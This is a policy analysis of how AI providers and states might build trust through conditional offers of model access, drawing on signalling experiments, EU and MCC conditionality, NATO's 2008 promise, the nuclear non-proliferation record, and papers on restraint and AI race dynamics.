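B should therefore not read too much into a refusal to be bound. In the worked example, of every 100 providers, 4 trustworthy ones and 42 untrustworthy ones fail to make the costly offer, so a refusal would cut B's confidence that the provider is trustworthy from 40% to about 9%. But trustworthy providers may also value their freedom, perhaps because they want to be able to cut off a thief at once. If they refuse as often as 60% of the time, B's confidence would fall only to 36%. A provider could address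 both B's concern and its own by exempting emergencies from the penalty, provided the contract said who decides what counts as an emergency.

### Reassurance between states that fear each other

An offer to a rival has to persuade it that the sender will hold back, which is often harder than persuading it that the sender will carry out a threat. In a security dilemma, two states with no wish to attack each other arm for their own protection, and each takes the other's weapons as a sign of hostility. Offensive realists in international relations argue that states can almost never be sure of each other's intentions and must assume the worst.

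Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) argues that trustworthy states can often reassure each other if they are willing to run greater risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy states are. Kydd models this as a two-round game. A benign state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, while a hostile state would rather exploit it. Both lose the same amount if exploited, but only the hostile state gives up a gain by cooperating.

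The first round concerns something minor and the second something important. If the first round is too minor, a hostile state also cooperates so that it can exploit its partner later. If it is too important, even a benign state won't risk cooperating. Between these extremes, only benign states cooperate. Kydd's model implies that this middle range always exists, however little the two states trust each other at the start, because states with less trust can begin with something smaller.

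Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates. A computer paired them at random and made each person either benign or hostile. In the second round, benign players earned $1 if both players cooperated and 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner, while hostile players earned 67 cents for mutual cooperation and $1 for exploitation. Exploited players got nothing, and if neither player cooperated, each got 33 cents. The first round used the same payments multiplied by a number from 0.2 to 2. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds.

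With these payments, a benign player in the second round should cooperate only if the partner is more likely than not to be benign. When the initial chance of a benign partner was one-third, cooperation therefore depended on what the players learned in the first round.

The mechanism worked as Kydd had described, but more weakly. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, less than 60% of the cooperative signals came from benign players. When it was worth twice as much, nearly 85% did, though fewer benign players cooperated at all. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But when initial trust was low, such pairs failed to do so 60% to 80% of the time even at those stakes. Distrust was therefore a real obstacle, contrary to Kydd's claim and much as offensive realists would expect.

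The first stage of B's offer, supervised use by its cyber agency, carries very little risk for the provider, which can watch every request and stop at any time. A provider with bad intentions would grant it as readily as a good one, so a successful first year should raise B's trust only slightly. The provider could make the first stage more informative by handing over something it cannot take back, such as the weights of an older model. This would tell B more because a provider that wanted leverage over B would lose some of it by doing so. The risk must still be small enough for a sincere provider to accept, which rules out starting with its best model.

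### What the condition reveals

A well-chosen condition can also help a provider judge its recipients. Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, applies this idea to NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Candidates had to meet set standards, and states committed to cooperation were more willing to do so than others. A year of audits could work the same way for access to AI. The audits would be a small burden for a government that already logs its use of the model and a much larger one for a government that means to pass the model on to someone else.

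A condition doesn't screen out careless recipients if they can meet it as easily as careful ones. If a provider asked B to buy its cloud services, for example, the provider would learn little about B from its compliance, but B would learn that the provider wanted the revenue. The withdrawn American draft rule on chips, which reportedly demanded foreign investment, sent a similar signal.

A security condition can also reveal that the provider doubts the recipient, and experiments suggest that people resent this. In a 2003 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, investors could send money to a trustee, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. Each investor named the amount they wanted back, and some could also threaten a fine if the trustee returned less. Trustees returned the most when the investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to, and the least when the investor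 threatened one. The threats reduced trustees' generosity mainly when the investor's demand was greedy, and had little effect when it was fair.

In a 2006 experiment, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had one player, the agent, decide how much to give up for the benefit of another, the principal. The principal could first impose a minimum. Most agents gave less when the principal did, and most of those who reacted badly described the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. With a low minimum, principals lost more from this reaction than the minimum secured, but a high minimum could make up for most of the loss.

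For a provider, the weakest condition would therefore be one that offends the recipient without protecting the model, such as a symbolic audit that a determined thief could easily pass. If every recipient must pass the same audit, B learns nothing about the provider's opinion of B in particular, but it would if its neighbours were exempt. A common standard can still cause offence, though, as the AI Diffusion Rule's middle group showed. A provider could soften the message by accepting a check on itself, for example by letting B's auditors inspect the logs of any decision to reduce B's access.

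### From students to governments

Experiments like these are good at isolating a cause. Quek left out the names and histories of countries so that only the cost of the signal would vary. In what they call a first test, Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model under conditions that favoured it. They fixed the payments and told players the exact odds that a partner was benign, which nobody can tell a government. A theory that fails under such conditions is probably a poor guide to the world outside the laboratory, whereas success shows only that the theory deserves harder tests. The weak effect of reassurance among distrustful players is therefore the more informative of their results.

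States also differ from students in ways that could push the results in either direction. Officials in a government may disagree about a deal, and their successors may see it differently. A government can use its intelligence agencies and its past dealings with a provider to judge the provider's claims. Far more is at stake than a dollar, which could make officials weigh evidence more carefully or fear being cheated more. Quek mentions one study in which members of an elite responded to costly signals much as a national sample did, which gives some reason to think the student results apply to officials. But in an earlier game that Quek ran, players with more resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, and those who received it were no more likely to give way than those who did not. A provider's honest and costly signal may therefore fail to change what a state does.

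The experiments on fines and minimums least resemble interstate bargaining. An official who resents an audit may still recommend the deal if the hospitals need the model. The results are more useful for predicting how cooperatively B's agency would behave after the deal was signed, such as whether it would report an incident that the logs did not show.

### How a leading state could demonstrate restraint

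Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply signalling theory to a scenario in which the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning AI powerful enough to overwhelm any other state. A rival that feared for its survival might attack first. Patell and Guest do not think such an advantage is technically certain, but the danger arises if rivals merely believe the United States could gain one. They ask how the United States could credibly commit to restraint, meaning that it would not threaten other states' survival even if it could.

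Two problems make ordinary signals weaker here than in the case of Country B. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. A fine of billions of dollars deters a government today but may mean little to one whose economy AI has transformed. The second is the type shift problem, in which the government itself changes. A president who sincerely intends restraint can change their mind or lose an election, and the new power may alter what leaders want.

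Sunk costs fail almost completely as signals under these conditions. In the example of Country B, the costly offer was informative because it deterred most untrustworthy providers. But an aggressive state on its way to overwhelming power would pay the same sum as a restrained one, because avoiding an early attack is worth even more to it than to a restrained state. Since both types send the signal, the rival's confidence doesn't change. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

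Tying hands can work, but only if the penalty is enormous. Patell and Guest show this in a simple game where V is what an aggressive state would gain by using its advantage and m is the penalty for breaking its promise. If m is at least as large as V, even an aggressive state keeps the promise, and the rival has no reason to attack. Aggressive and non-aggressive states make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing about the state's intentions, but it is safe because the penalty has changed the state's incentives. Public disapproval is unlikely to be a large enough penalty, since American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little left to threaten the state with.

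Reducible costs are more promising. Washington could place assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its word. But it is hard to decide when to return them, because an aggressive government could wait until it had them back and then act. Patell and Guest therefore suggest putting many AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American developers would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington turned aggressive. Washington might still try to take them back by force, or hold so many chips at home that the loss hardly mattered.

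This idea may also apply to tiered access. A provider that ran part of its service from data centres in B would have something to lose there if it broke the agreement. B might not be able to run the model without the provider's help, but both sides would then have an asset at risk.

A more radical option is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action today that makes it difficult or impossible to overpower others later. The United States might build AI systems that lack the relevant abilities, or that refuse to use them even when the operator insists. Patell and Guest list four difficulties:

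- Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably.
- Rivals would need to verify the systems they knew about and also rule out secret ones.
- An AI that did only civilian research could still produce discoveries with military uses.
- A safe system could help to build an unsafe successor.

They also discuss weapons that fire only in response to an attack, and a mechanism that would automatically disable key American assets after a first strike. Either would need sensors that neither side could fool. They compare the disabling mechanism with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

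The measures available in the near term are much milder. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that say how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand to be consulted before any use of force. These measures are easy to reverse. Announcing new Pentagon rules for secret weapons derived from AI could even backfire, because rivals might conclude that such weapons were close.

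Patell and Guest's best answer to these objections is that rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 50% chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The combined risk is 12.5%, so an attack makes sense only if losing independence would be more than 8 times as bad as the war. If mild measures halved the chance that Washington would use its advantage this way, losing independence would have to be more than 16 times as bad. Modest reassurance could therefore be enough to prevent a war, though it would be useless against a rival that was certain it would lose its independence.

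That argument is sound within limits, but it is most convincing while AI is still weak. As AI improves, the first two chances rise, and everything then depends on the third, which is the hardest to influence. The case for restraint would therefore be stronger if Washington negotiated the more binding mechanisms during the present uncertainty, before rivals needed them. Reiter's evidence that states avoid binding themselves gives reason to doubt that it will, and Patell and Guest themselves say that American agreement to the most demanding mechanisms is very unlikely today. To those who see restraint as a gift to adversaries, they reply that the United States would benefit most from avoiding the war.

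### Is the race a trust dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) propose that states agree not to build artificial superintelligence at all, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Advocates of an American race to build it assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and conclude that the race would then be self-defeating. Rivals would have reason to attack the project or steal from it. The rapid progress needed for such an advantage would make the system harder to control. The few people who controlled it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

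They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, often called a stag hunt, rather than the more familiar prisoner's dilemma. In their example, two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by doing what the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would do better by racing whatever the other did, so promises of restraint would be worthless without enforcement.

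Let q be the chance that the other side holds back. With these numbers, holding back yields 10q on average and racing yields 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better once q exceeds one-ninth, or about 11%. A state therefore needs very little trust in the other side. Katzke and Futerman accordingly argue that inspections need not be perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race.

The result depends heavily on what a state would get by racing alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other was holding back. If it were worth 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough. Leaders who believe that their scientists can control superintelligence, and that it would make their country permanently safe, will put the figure high. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are good reasons to put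 it low, but the leaders' beliefs determine which game they are playing. Two states could also value racing alone differently, so that one faced a trust dilemma and the other a prisoner's dilemma. The benign players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment faced this uncertainty and often failed to cooperate.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a state might race even though it takes the dangers seriously. In their example, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it goes ahead. By the same reasoning, it would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, so evidence about what China was doing could change the decision.

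They expect such evidence to be available, because a project of this kind would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far less computing power. Inspectors probably also could not easily tell a superintelligence project from a commercial one, since developers train ordinary frontier models in very large data centres too. An agreement would need a limit on training runs that both sides could measure, and that limit would also affect commercial models.

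Unlike Patell and Guest, Katzke and Futerman hold that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake, so they rely on verification. They propose checking whether a country is building a giant data centre, which is easier than checking whether it would use overwhelming power responsibly, because inspectors cannot verify future conduct. Offers of access contribute little to this kind of verification, because a rival that is allowed to use a finished model still cannot see what its maker is training next.

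## Promises that pay out later

Country B would have to pass a year of audits before it got wider use of the model, and it would get a seat on the governing board only "later". These promises are worth less to B than the same access today, and the difference is simple to calculate.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the access will be worth 10 to B on the day it arrives, and meeting the provider's conditions costs B 5 now. B's officials think there is an 80% chance that the provider will deliver. They also value a benefit that arrives in a year at 0.9 of the same benefit today, partly because B's hospitals remain exposed while they wait. Economists call this number the discount factor. B should comply only if the promise is worth more than the cost:

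p × δ^t × V > C

Here p is the chance of delivery, δ the yearly discount factor, t the delay in years, V the value of the access and C the cost of complying. With a delay of one year, the promise is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2, so B should accept. The table gives the promise's value for longer delays, and B should refuse whenever that value is below 5.

| Delay | 80% chance of delivery | 60% chance of delivery | 80% chance that shrinks by a tenth each year |
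|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.2 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 2 years | 6.5 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 4 years | 5.2 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 5 years | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

At 80% confidence, B can wait four years but not five. At 60%, two years is too long. The last column is probably the most realistic, because elections, new executives or new models can end a promise in any year. In that column, B should refuse a three-year delay, although it starts with the same 80% confidence.

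The reward may also lose value during the wait. If the offer names a particular model, and that model loses half its value within a year as better ones appear, a one-year promise is worth only 0.8 × 0.9 × 5 = 3.6. B would do better to ask for whichever model the provider's other trusted partners have on the delivery date. The provider may hesitate to agree because it cannot yet know how dangerous that model will be.

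B can accept a longer delay if complying benefits it even when the provider never delivers. Security upgrades, for example, protect B's hospitals either way. If they are worth 2 to B, the promise only has to make up the remaining 3, and B can accept a five-year delay even at 60%. A condition that helps only the provider, such as buying its cloud services, leaves B with the full loss if the promise fails. A provider that cannot deliver soon should therefore ask for things that B has its own reasons to do.

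### After the recipient has paid

B's compliance may itself make delivery less likely. Suppose the provider requires B to hand over its records of past cyberattacks, which are worth 4 to the provider. The provider would lose 3 by delivering the access and 2, in reputation, by breaking its word. When it signs, the deal is worth 1 to it, and it may sincerely intend to keep its promise. Once it has the records, however, it loses less by refusing than by delivering. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best when announced is no longer best when it has to be carried out. North Korea came to suspect Washington of something similar while waiting for delayed reactors.

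B cannot take its records back. If the condition had been to keep a rival's models out of government offices, B could readmit them, and the provider would still have something to lose by refusing. Recipients therefore keep more leverage when they can reverse what they did to meet a condition. Providers may prefer irreversible conditions for the same reason.

If the provider delivers first, the recipient faces the same temptation. *Does Conditionality Work?* (Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher, 2011) describes how Kenya agreed with aid donors on agricultural reform four times in 15 years and backtracked each time after the money had arrived. Donors' threats to withhold money were hardly credible, because aid agencies and their country desks had budgets to spend. The International Monetary Fund pays its loans in instalments to discourage backtracking, but it has often waived the conditions for the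 next instalment, which weakens the recipient's reason to comply.

### Starting small

The usual remedy is to begin with a small exchange and raise the stakes as each side keeps its word. The economist Joel Watson argues that a partner who would not benefit from long-term cooperation may then cheat early, when little is at stake. States commonly reduce their arms in phases because a country that carried out a huge agreement at once would be in serious trouble if the other side did not.

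A small first step can lead B to accept a deal it would otherwise refuse. Suppose B is 40% confident that its provider is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy provider always delivers while an untrustworthy one never does. With a one-year delay, the whole deal is worth 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 = 3.6 to B, less than its cost of 5. Now suppose B first pays 1 for access worth 2, to arrive in a year. This trial loses B 0.28 on average. But if the access arrives, B knows that the provider is trustworthy and can pay 4 for the remaining 8, again with a year's delay, at a gain of 3.2. This second step adds about 1.15 after allowing for the 40% chance of reaching it and the extra year, so the staged deal gains B about 0.87 on average. If the provider is untrustworthy, B loses 1 instead of 5.

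As in Kydd's two-round game, a trial that is too small reveals nothing, because an untrustworthy provider would also deliver it to collect the larger payment. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* analyses the most efficient schedules for two partners who are unsure of each other. The partners generally start small, cheats reveal themselves quickly, and two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. In Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), where the partners must have no wish to rewrite their plan along the way, they still start small, but cheats no longer reveal themselves quickly. B therefore has some reason to want the whole schedule in writing at the start.

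Four economists tested gradually rising stakes on 256 people, mostly students, at Renmin University of China in Beijing in July 2010. In each round, players in fixed groups of four either paid a set stake into a common project or paid nothing. If all four paid, each got back double the stake. If anyone held back, those who had paid lost their money. Players learned only whether the whole group had paid, and they did not know the later stakes. The main comparison had 18 groups for each schedule of stakes.

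| Schedule | Stakes in rounds 1 to 6 | Stake in rounds 7 to 12 | Groups that succeeded in round 7 | Groups that succeeded in round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 14 | 14 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Sudden jump | 2 | 14 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Gradual rise | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 14 | 66.7% | 61.1% |

In two of the 18 sessions the highest stake was 12. Groups whose stake rose gradually did better than groups that started with a high stake, and the difference was statistically significant. They also did better than groups whose stake jumped suddenly, but that difference fell just short of the conventional threshold for significance. The gradual and sudden-jump groups both started at a stake of 2 and did about equally well until round 7. When the stake then jumped, a few players in groups that had been succeeding stopped paying, and one such player was enough to make a group fail. After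 a failed round, groups succeeded in the next one less than a fifth of the time. If people in government behave similarly, a provider that misses a small early delivery may find the damage hard to repair.

The experiment removed the hardest part of B's problem, because its players faced a trust dilemma, in which fear was the only obstacle. *Starting Small* reports an experiment with a two-round prisoner's dilemma, where cheating pays. The second round is larger than the first, but not too much larger, in an attempt to make use of the fact that some people will cooperate if the other player is likely enough to do so. In an earlier experiment of this type, James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson (2006) found that starting small was the best of the schedules, but cooperation was still low in the high-stakes round.

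B's provider may gain by cheating, so its situation is closer to these games than to the Beijing experiment. There is also a large jump in the offer, from using the model to helping govern it. An intermediate step, such as a vote on the rules for audits, would be a better test of the provider's willingness to share power than two years of good service.

### The prospect of joining the European Union

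EU enlargement is the most thoroughly studied promise of this kind. A candidate changes its laws and institutions for years and becomes a member only at the end. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2007), in *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighborhood*, studied 36 countries in Eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean. For each year from 1988 to 2000, they recorded what the EU was offering a country, from nothing tangible through partnership and association to membership, and how credible the offer was. They compared this with the country's political rights four years later, as scored by Freedom House on a seven-point scale. Their controls included income, life expectancy, trade with the EU and democratic neighbours.

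In their simplest estimate, countries with a credible prospect of EU membership scored 3.2 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 6, than countries with no tangible offer. When they compared each country only with itself over time, the gain was 1.2 points, which is still large on that scale. The smaller figure is safer because the EU made its most credible offers first to the Central European countries, which may have differed from the rest in ways the other measures missed. Lesser offers did not have consistent effects. In the published article, Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) conclude that partnership and cooperation do not reliably promote democracy without an offer of membership.

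The study provides less evidence about delay. In the estimates just mentioned, a less credible prospect of membership, at 3.1 and 1.1 points, did almost as well as a credible one. Credibility mattered more in other versions of the estimates, and for civil liberties only the credible prospect had a statistically clear effect. But the EU first offered Eastern Europe membership in 1993, so the oldest such promise in the data was seven years old, and countries had not yet had time to lose patience.

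The EU confirmed at Thessaloniki in June 2003 that the Western Balkans' future lay inside the Union, but by mid-2025 only Croatia had joined. Even if the promise had been certain, a country with an annual discount factor of 0.9 would value a reward 20 years away at about an eighth of its full worth. For a politician who expects to hold office for four or eight years, it may be worth almost nothing, while independent courts can make that politician lose power immediately.

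Governments promised a later reward can make the easy changes and postpone the hard ones. Richter and Wunsch, in *How EU conditionality entrenches state capture in the Western Balkans*, found that formal compliance with the EU's conditions rose steadily while liberal democracy declined across the Western Balkans. BiEPAG's *From Norms to Noise* (2025), a policy brief on the region, argues that the EU has lost much of its leverage and that backsliding has continued unchecked. LSE's *Why the EU should open accession negotiations with Albania and North Macedonia* (2019) compares Southeast European candidates with the countries that joined in 2004 and 2007. Both groups were promised full membership, so it attributes the difference between them to the credibility of the promise.

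Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because the EU also moved slowly with governments that were not reforming. North Macedonia is a clearer test. It changed its name in February 2019, a very visible and painful concession, to settle a dispute with Greece, which had blocked its path to EU membership. France then blocked the opening of accession talks in October 2019, and Bulgaria did so in 2020 over a dispute about language and history. The talks formally opened in July 2022, but North Macedonia had to agree to change its constitution before they could advance. A recipient that meets its condition and is then given a new one will reasonably trust the next promise less, and so will its neighbours.

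Schimmelfennig and Scholtz argue that the EU's promise of membership becomes more credible once accession talks begin, because the EU would lose what it had invested in negotiating and preparing its own institutions if it stopped. In 2007, they noted that the EU had not broken off talks since France vetoed British membership in 1963. They also warn that the more a reward burdens the EU, the more candidates doubt that the EU will deliver it. The same caution applies to B's board seat. The provider could begin to reassure B by drafting the board's rules and reserving a place during the audit year, although it would lose little by abandoning either step.

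### The Millennium Challenge Corporation

In 2002 President George W. Bush announced a new kind of foreign aid for poor countries that had already shown they governed well. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), the agency that distributes it, began work in 2004. It scored countries on 16 indicators from outside sources, such as immunisation rates, inflation and civil liberties. To qualify, a country had to beat the median of its income group on at least half the indicators in each of three categories. It also had to beat the median on control of corruption. Countries that qualified could sign a "compact", a grant programme lasting several years. In the first 20 compacts, the money averaged 6% of the recipient's yearly economic output and reached 23% in Lesotho.

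Countries that narrowly missed qualifying for a full MCC compact could get a smaller "threshold" programme to help them improve. Devex's *Does the MCC effect exist?* discusses a survey of policymakers and practitioners, who often saw the hope of a full compact as a reason threshold programmes succeeded. The survey measured perceptions, however, and people who run a programme may overrate its influence.

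Öhler and colleagues looked for the effect in the countries' scores on a World Bank index of corruption control, which runs from −2.5 to +2.5, with higher scores for better control. They expected the offer to work best on countries just below the median, which could qualify with moderate effort. They compared the 14 countries in this group with 48 others that were either already above the median or too far below it.

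| Average score | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 countries just below the median | −0.75 | −0.79 | −0.91 | −0.82 | −0.76 | −0.75 |
| 48 other countries | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.65 | −0.63 | −0.60 |

Between 2000 and 2002, before the offer could have had an effect, the 14 countries fell by 0.12. Over the next two years they rose by 0.09, a swing of 0.21. The other countries swung by 0.07 in the opposite direction. The estimated effect of the announcement is the difference between the two swings, about 0.28, which is statistically significant at the 1% level. The 14 countries thus appear to have reacted before the agency had paid anyone.

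The improvement is less impressive over a longer period. The 14 countries had their worst average in 2002, so part of the rise may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway. Their average was still slightly below its 2000 level in 2004, and in 2008 it was the same as in 1998. Öhler and colleagues found that the incentive appeared to weaken over time, which they connect with growing uncertainty about when the money would come and how much there would be. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Millennium Challenge Corporation*, the original plan was for $5 billion a year, but Congress provided about $900 million a year from 2011 to 2019. In the formula for Country B, both the value of the reward and the chance of getting it had dropped.

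Other studies also find a partial effect. USAID OIG (2018), a report by the inspector general who audits the agency, cites an early analysis in which candidate countries reformed about 25% more indicators after the announcement than before. The researchers considered the results inconclusive because they had so little data. Brookings' *Where has the Millennium Challenge Corporation succeeded and failed to incentivize reform* describes a larger project, which used 14,000 observations on 118 countries and found an effect in 45 of them (38%) between 2004 and 2010. The offer worked best where the president or prime minister wanted the country to qualify and gave a team of specialists the authority to make changes. It seems to have strengthened people who already favoured reform more than it persuaded others.

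The same project found that countries that regularly voted with the United States at the United Nations were less likely to reform, probably because their governments expected American money anyway. An AI provider could have this problem with close allies. If B is confident that its friendship with the provider's home government will get it the model, it has little reason to work hard on the audits.

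Öhler and colleagues summarise a proposal by the economist Jakob Svensson to make both the promise and the threat more credible. The donor commits a total sum to a group of countries and divides it according to their relative performance. It then saves nothing by refusing a country that has done well, and it has a better use for the money if a country does badly. An AI provider could similarly set aside a fixed amount of computing time for ten mid-sized states and divide it according to their audit results. The total would need protection from later cuts, which the MCC's budget did not have. Competition can also discourage the weakest states, which may stop trying if the leaders keep improving and the reward seems out of reach.

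### NATO's promise to Ukraine and Georgia

At a summit in Bucharest on 3 April 2008, the leaders of NATO's 26 members agreed that Ukraine and Georgia "will become members of NATO". NATO (2008) named the next step, a Membership Action Plan, which prepares a country to join, and asked the allies' foreign ministers to make a first assessment in December. It gave no date for membership.

The wording was a compromise. President Bush wanted to give both countries a MAP at once. Germany, France and several smaller members refused, saying that neither country was ready and that the step could antagonise Russia, as Christian Today's *NATO promises Ukraine and Georgia entry one day* reported. The summit therefore promised eventual membership but withheld the first step towards it. In a talk published in the Heritage Foundation's *The Bucharest Summit*, Kurt Volker, a senior American diplomat, still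 called the promise "an extraordinary step" and a commitment. But Ukraine and Georgia could see that at least two large members, each with a veto, were in no hurry to admit them.

Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008. In December NATO's foreign ministers gave Georgia and Ukraine yearly cooperation programmes instead of Membership Action Plans. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of the country in 2022. People disagree about what NATO's promise of membership contributed to these wars.

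The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 2014 that Western policy, including NATO's 2008 promise, had provoked Russia by threatening a vital interest. The Russian diplomat Sergei Ryabkov said in Bucharest that the pledge had badly soured relations, and the war in Georgia followed within four months. In December 2021 Moscow demanded that NATO formally disavow the 2008 statement. The timing in Ukraine fits Mearsheimer's argument less well. A 2010 law keeping Ukraine out of military alliances was still in force when Russia took Crimea, and the crisis had begun when Ukraine's president refused to sign an agreement with the EU.

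Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, took nearly the opposite view in April 2022, on the anniversary of the summit. He blamed leaders who had hidden a refusal behind a friendly statement and left Ukraine in a "grey zone" between NATO and Russia. On this reading, the fault was the promise's vagueness. Admitting Ukraine might have deterred Russia, and saying nothing might have calmed it, but a promise with no date did neither. It also gave Russia a way to block membership, because the allies were unlikely to admit a country partly occupied by Russian troops. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor in 2008, replied through a spokeswoman that she stood by her decision.

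A Membership Action Plan (MAP) would not have closed this gap quickly. Macedonia received one in 1999 but did not join NATO until 2020, and a MAP does not oblige NATO members to defend a country that is still preparing to join. Zelensky's argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of an open-ended promise than as a case for the MAP that Bush wanted.

Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, replied to Mearsheimer in 2014 that Russia's conduct had changed because of its domestic politics. Relations had improved for several years after the Georgian war, then worsened after Vladimir Putin faced mass protests in 2011 and 2012. If McFaul is right, the promise was mainly a pretext. His account explains the timing in Ukraine better than Mearsheimer's, but it explains Georgia less well, because Russia acted there before the protests. Even in Georgia, the promise was only one of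 several causes, since the conflict over the country's breakaway regions dated from the early 1990s.

The dispute will probably continue, because nobody can test what would have happened if the summit had left the sentence out. The criticism that the promise was vague needs the fewest assumptions. Whether or not the promise moved Russia to attack, it exposed Ukraine and Georgia to any hostility it caused as soon as it was announced, but would protect them only once it was fulfilled. Deferred access to a frontier model carries a milder version of this risk. A rival power that objects to B's alignment with the provider can punish B during the audit year, before B has received anything beyond supervised use.

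The leaders also told Macedonia at Bucharest that they would invite it to join once it had settled its dispute with Greece over its name. This promise had no date either, but its condition was clear, and everyone could tell whether Macedonia had met it. NATO admitted the country 13 months after it changed its name in February 2019. The EU, which had received the same concession, took more than three years to open membership talks.

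## Technology in return for restraint: the nuclear record

Nuclear suppliers have asked states to give up nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear power. This is closer to what an AI provider might want from a rival than the internal reforms that the EU, the MCC and NATO asked of candidates.

### The treaty of 1968

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers share peaceful technology and that a new international agency keep watch over it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. The United States and the Soviet Union trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors. The reactors carried a risk because some of the uranium in a reactor turns into plutonium, and a country that can separate the plutonium has the main ingredient of a bomb.

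By the end of 1966 the two superpowers had agreed that a treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading, but many other states objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. Stafford and Trager recount in *The IAEA Solution* (2022) that the UN General Assembly approved the draft in June 1968 only after the superpowers had added guarantees on peaceful technology. The historian Dane Swango rejects the idea that the treaty was a trade, because Washington had not committed itself to helping signatories and also shared technology with some states that did not sign. But Swango also reports that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies said they could not join without something in return. Washington may have intended to give little while the others signed expecting more.

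Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the IAEA inspect the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Article IV gives every member the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. A member can leave on three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

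As a conditional offer, the treaty is precise about the condition and the checks but vague about the reward, since Article IV specifies no quantity, date or supplier. Enforcement is also weak. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the IAEA can only report a suspected violation, and that any sanctions are up to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states each have a veto.

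### How suppliers added conditions

India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974. It had made the plutonium in a research reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear trade. In 1978 the United States began requiring its customers to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. The group adopted the same rule in 1992.

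Washington later asked some partners for stricter commitments. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed not to make its own nuclear fuel, since the same plants can produce material for bombs. American officials called this the "gold standard", and Taiwan accepted it too. Cleary reports in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that the State Department then seemed embarrassed by its success. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior arms-control official, disliked the label because it implied that other agreements were inadequate.

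These conditions contributed to a dispute about what Article IV promises. The article calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right" but requires members to exercise it in conformity with their promise not to seek weapons. The American statement in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* stresses that requirement and accuses some states of making spurious claims about their rights. The Iranian newspaper Iran Daily emphasizes the right itself, complaining that states without nuclear weapons have been distrusted when they tried to exercise it.

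The treaty is therefore membership-style in form, but the supply of technology under it is largely partnership-style. Every member has the right to take part in the exchange, but a much smaller group of exporters sets the conditions, and most recipients have no vote in that group. The stricter rules also made membership more valuable. Stafford and Trager cite research by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, according to which some states joined the treaty because suppliers had begun to require membership.

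### When sharing stops a race

Stafford and Trager ask whether a similar trade could slow a race to build AI. Their model has two countries, a leader and a laggard. In each period, either can fund research, which may yield a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery could be "transformative AI", which ends the race and makes its discoverer the winner. Until then, a country gets the full benefit of knowledge that only it has, and the two split the benefit of knowledge they share.

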